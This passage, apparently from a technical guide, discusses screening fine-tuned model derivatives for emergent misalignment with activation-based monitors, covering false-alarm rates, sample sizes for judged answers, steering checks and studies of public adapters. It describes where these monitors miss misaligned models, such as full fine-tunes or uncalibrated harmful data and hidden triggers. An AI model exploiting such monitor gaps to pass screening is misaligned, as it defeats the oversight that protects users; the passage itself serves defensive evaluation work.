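A benign control takes more work to produce than a negative example in the spam study, which is a single email, because each control requires a training run and a set of judged answers. Public derivatives of the same base model can serve as controls without a new training run, but the tester should first judge answers from the highest-scoring ones, in case any of them is misaligned.

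### Expected flags among 1,000 derivatives

Suppose a tester screens 1,000 fine-tuned models and 20 of them are misaligned. At the persona direction's error rates (3.7% missed, 25.5% falsely flagged), the screen catches about 19 of the 20 but also flags about 250 of the other 980, so only about 7% of the flagged models are misaligned. At the seven-trait monitor's rates (1.8% missed, 2.0% falsely flagged), it catches about 20 and falsely flags about 20, so about half of the flagged models are misaligned.

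The difference comes almost entirely from the false positive rate, because harmless derivatives outnumber misaligned ones by 49 to 1. The share of misaligned derivatives matters just as much. Only 9% of the seven-trait monitor's flags would be correct if that share were 0.2%, compared with 85% if it were 10%.

The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how common emergent misalignment is among public derivatives. The error rates come from laboratory checkpoints, which include few heavily trained harmless models. The rates are uncertain even for the laboratory checkpoints, and the 95% intervals from Nghiem and colleagues correspond to 4 to 43 false alarms for the seven-trait monitor and about 115 to 410 for the persona direction.

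The persona direction also shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms. With a random forest instead of ridge regression, it missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 8.4% of safe ones. Among the 1,000 derivatives, that would mean about two more misses and 168 fewer false alarms than with ridge regression. Ridge regression is therefore preferable only if a miss is at least 76 times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible if checking a flag takes a few minutes of computation and a missed model would give medical advice to thousands of people.

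With these numbers, if each flagged derivative needs 49 judged answers, following up the flags from 1,000 derivatives takes about 1,900 answers for the seven-trait monitor and 13,200 for the persona direction. Judging all 1,000 takes 49,000. Screening also requires calibration, for which Nghiem and colleagues used 156 checkpoints per base model with 72 answers each, or about 11,200 answers. Including calibration, the seven-trait monitor takes fewer answers than judging every derivative after about 240 derivatives of one base model, and the persona direction does after about 310.

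### What public derivatives look like

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, by Yoshida and colleagues (August 2026), gives an idea of how varied real derivatives are. The researchers downloaded 213 adapters from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, with 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B. Judging by their names, the adapters include translators, a legal assistant, a medical model and one that talks like a pirate. The researchers gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A judge model scored every answer from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully), and the researchers subtracted the base model's average score in each category.

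In many categories, the standard deviation between fine-tuned models was larger than the average shift. Some models became more willing to help with harmful requests and others less willing, even though they shared a base model. The researchers conclude that each fine-tuned model needs its own evaluation in each category.

Harmful compliance means doing harm when a user asks for it, whereas emergent misalignment means giving harmful answers to innocent questions. Because these behaviors differ, the results from these 213 adapters cannot replace the assumed 2%, and a misalignment direction might not detect the shifts found in them.

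The study includes one test of activations from real derivatives, as a baseline for another method. Yoshida and colleagues trained classifiers on last-token activations to predict whether compliance in a category had risen, fallen or stayed about the same. The prompt was a question about the model's own change in safety rather than a neutral one. On adapters from new uploaders, the classifier was right 66.4% of the time for Qwen and 50.9% for Gemma, compared with 64.6% and 53.7% for a rule that always predicted the most common training label. It outperformed the rule for both models on macro-F1, which gives rare outcomes equal weight (61.4% against 26.2% for Qwen, 37.9% against 23.3% for Gemma). So the activations carry some information about behavior in models not built for the experiment, but much less than the laboratory results might suggest. The test covered only 12 Qwen and nine Gemma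 adapters.

The collection probably contains fewer independent cases than adapters, since eleven of the Qwen adapters appear to be checkpoints of one run, saved between steps 60 and 500. The researchers kept all adapters from one uploader on the same side of the split between training and test data, and a tester who uses public derivatives as controls should do the same. All 213 are adapters rather than full fine-tunes, and they are not a random sample. Many come from safety research, including a Gemma adapter that seems to reproduce the insecure-code organism and another that seems to be its secure-code control.

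### Following up a flag

The next step after a flag is to have the derivative answer open-ended questions and a judge rate the answers. If the true misalignment rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers contain no misaligned one is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 6\%$ this falls below 5% at $n = 49$, so 49 answers with none misaligned are enough to rule out a rate of 6% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 2% or more takes 149.

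An answer counts toward this total only if the judge can score it. If a fifth of the answers are refusals, gibberish or unrelated code, the tester has to generate about 62 to get 49 that count.

Many acceptable models will fail a test that allows no misaligned answers. A derivative with a true misalignment rate of 2% has a 63% chance of giving at least one misaligned answer in 49. The tester can instead collect 78 answers and allow one to be misaligned, or collect 103 and allow two. Deciding on the number beforehand is important, because a tester who keeps adding answers until the result looks acceptable will clear too many bad models.

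Answers to the same question are not independent. With $m$ answers to each question and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ answers are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the tester collects 50 answers to each of eight questions and the correlation is 0.2. The 400 answers are then worth only about 37, fewer than the 49 required. In the extreme case, where a model always responds to a given question in the same way, eight questions without a misaligned answer only rule out rates above 31%. Asking 50 different questions once each is much more informative and takes an eighth of the computation.

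If the judge finds misaligned answers, a person should read them to catch the judge's errors. A rate of misaligned answers clearly above the danger line is enough reason to reject the derivative, whatever its projection score.

Steering can then help show whether the direction contributes to the behavior. The tester subtracts the direction from the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers the same questions, then repeats the test with random vectors of equal length. If only the misalignment direction lowers the misalignment rate while the answers remain coherent, the tester probably flagged the model for the right reason. If random vectors lower the rate equally well, the intervention is just disrupting the model. If nothing lowers the rate, the model may be misaligned in a way the direction does not capture, and the tester should consider adding the model to the calibration set as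 a new kind of case.

The comparison needs about 19 random vectors, so that a misalignment direction no better than a random one has only a 5% chance of producing the largest reduction of the 20. The rates also have to be high enough to measure. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 200 independent answers in each condition, and detecting a fall from 6% to 3% takes about 750. Nghiem and colleagues used steering only to choose a layer and did not test random vectors, so their results do not show how often this check would confirm a flag. The check is most useful for badly misaligned derivatives and for testers who want to improve the screen. A tester who only has to accept or reject a model can skip it and rely on the judged answers.

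### What a low score permits

A low score justifies testing a derivative's behavior later. How much later depends on whether the derivative resembles the models used for calibration. The next table again assumes 2% of derivatives are misaligned, and applies error rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured in different situations.

| Situation | Missed | Safe flagged | Misaligned share of unflagged derivatives |
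|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, LoRA runs like those in calibration | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| Persona direction, same runs | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.10% |
| Seven traits, LoRA calibration applied to full fine-tunes | 21.7% | 0% | 0.44% |
| Seven traits, calibrated without harmful advice or extreme sports, tested on harmful advice | 68.0% | 0% | 1.4% |

In the first two situations, a low score lowers the probability of misalignment by a factor of at least 20. In the last, it hardly changes the probability. A tester who does not know what data or method the developer used cannot tell which row applies. A developer who presents a low score as evidence of safety should therefore say which base model, training methods and kinds of harmful data the calibration covered.

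A low score is, at best, evidence that a derivative lacks emergent misalignment visible on ordinary prompts. It does not show that the derivative refuses harmful requests, that it has no hidden trigger, or that its base model was safe. A derivative should go through behavioral testing regardless of its score if a single bad answer in its intended use could do serious harm.

The tester should also judge some unflagged derivatives chosen at random. If the tester judges only flagged models, missed ones never enter the calibration data and the screen appears to have no misses. But finding no misaligned model among 100 unflagged derivatives only shows that their misaligned share is probably below 3%, and the share assumed before any screening was already 2%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 unflagged derivatives, again with none misaligned. An audit of that size would still be worthwhile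 for an organization that screens thousands of derivatives, because it measures misses among the models that people release.
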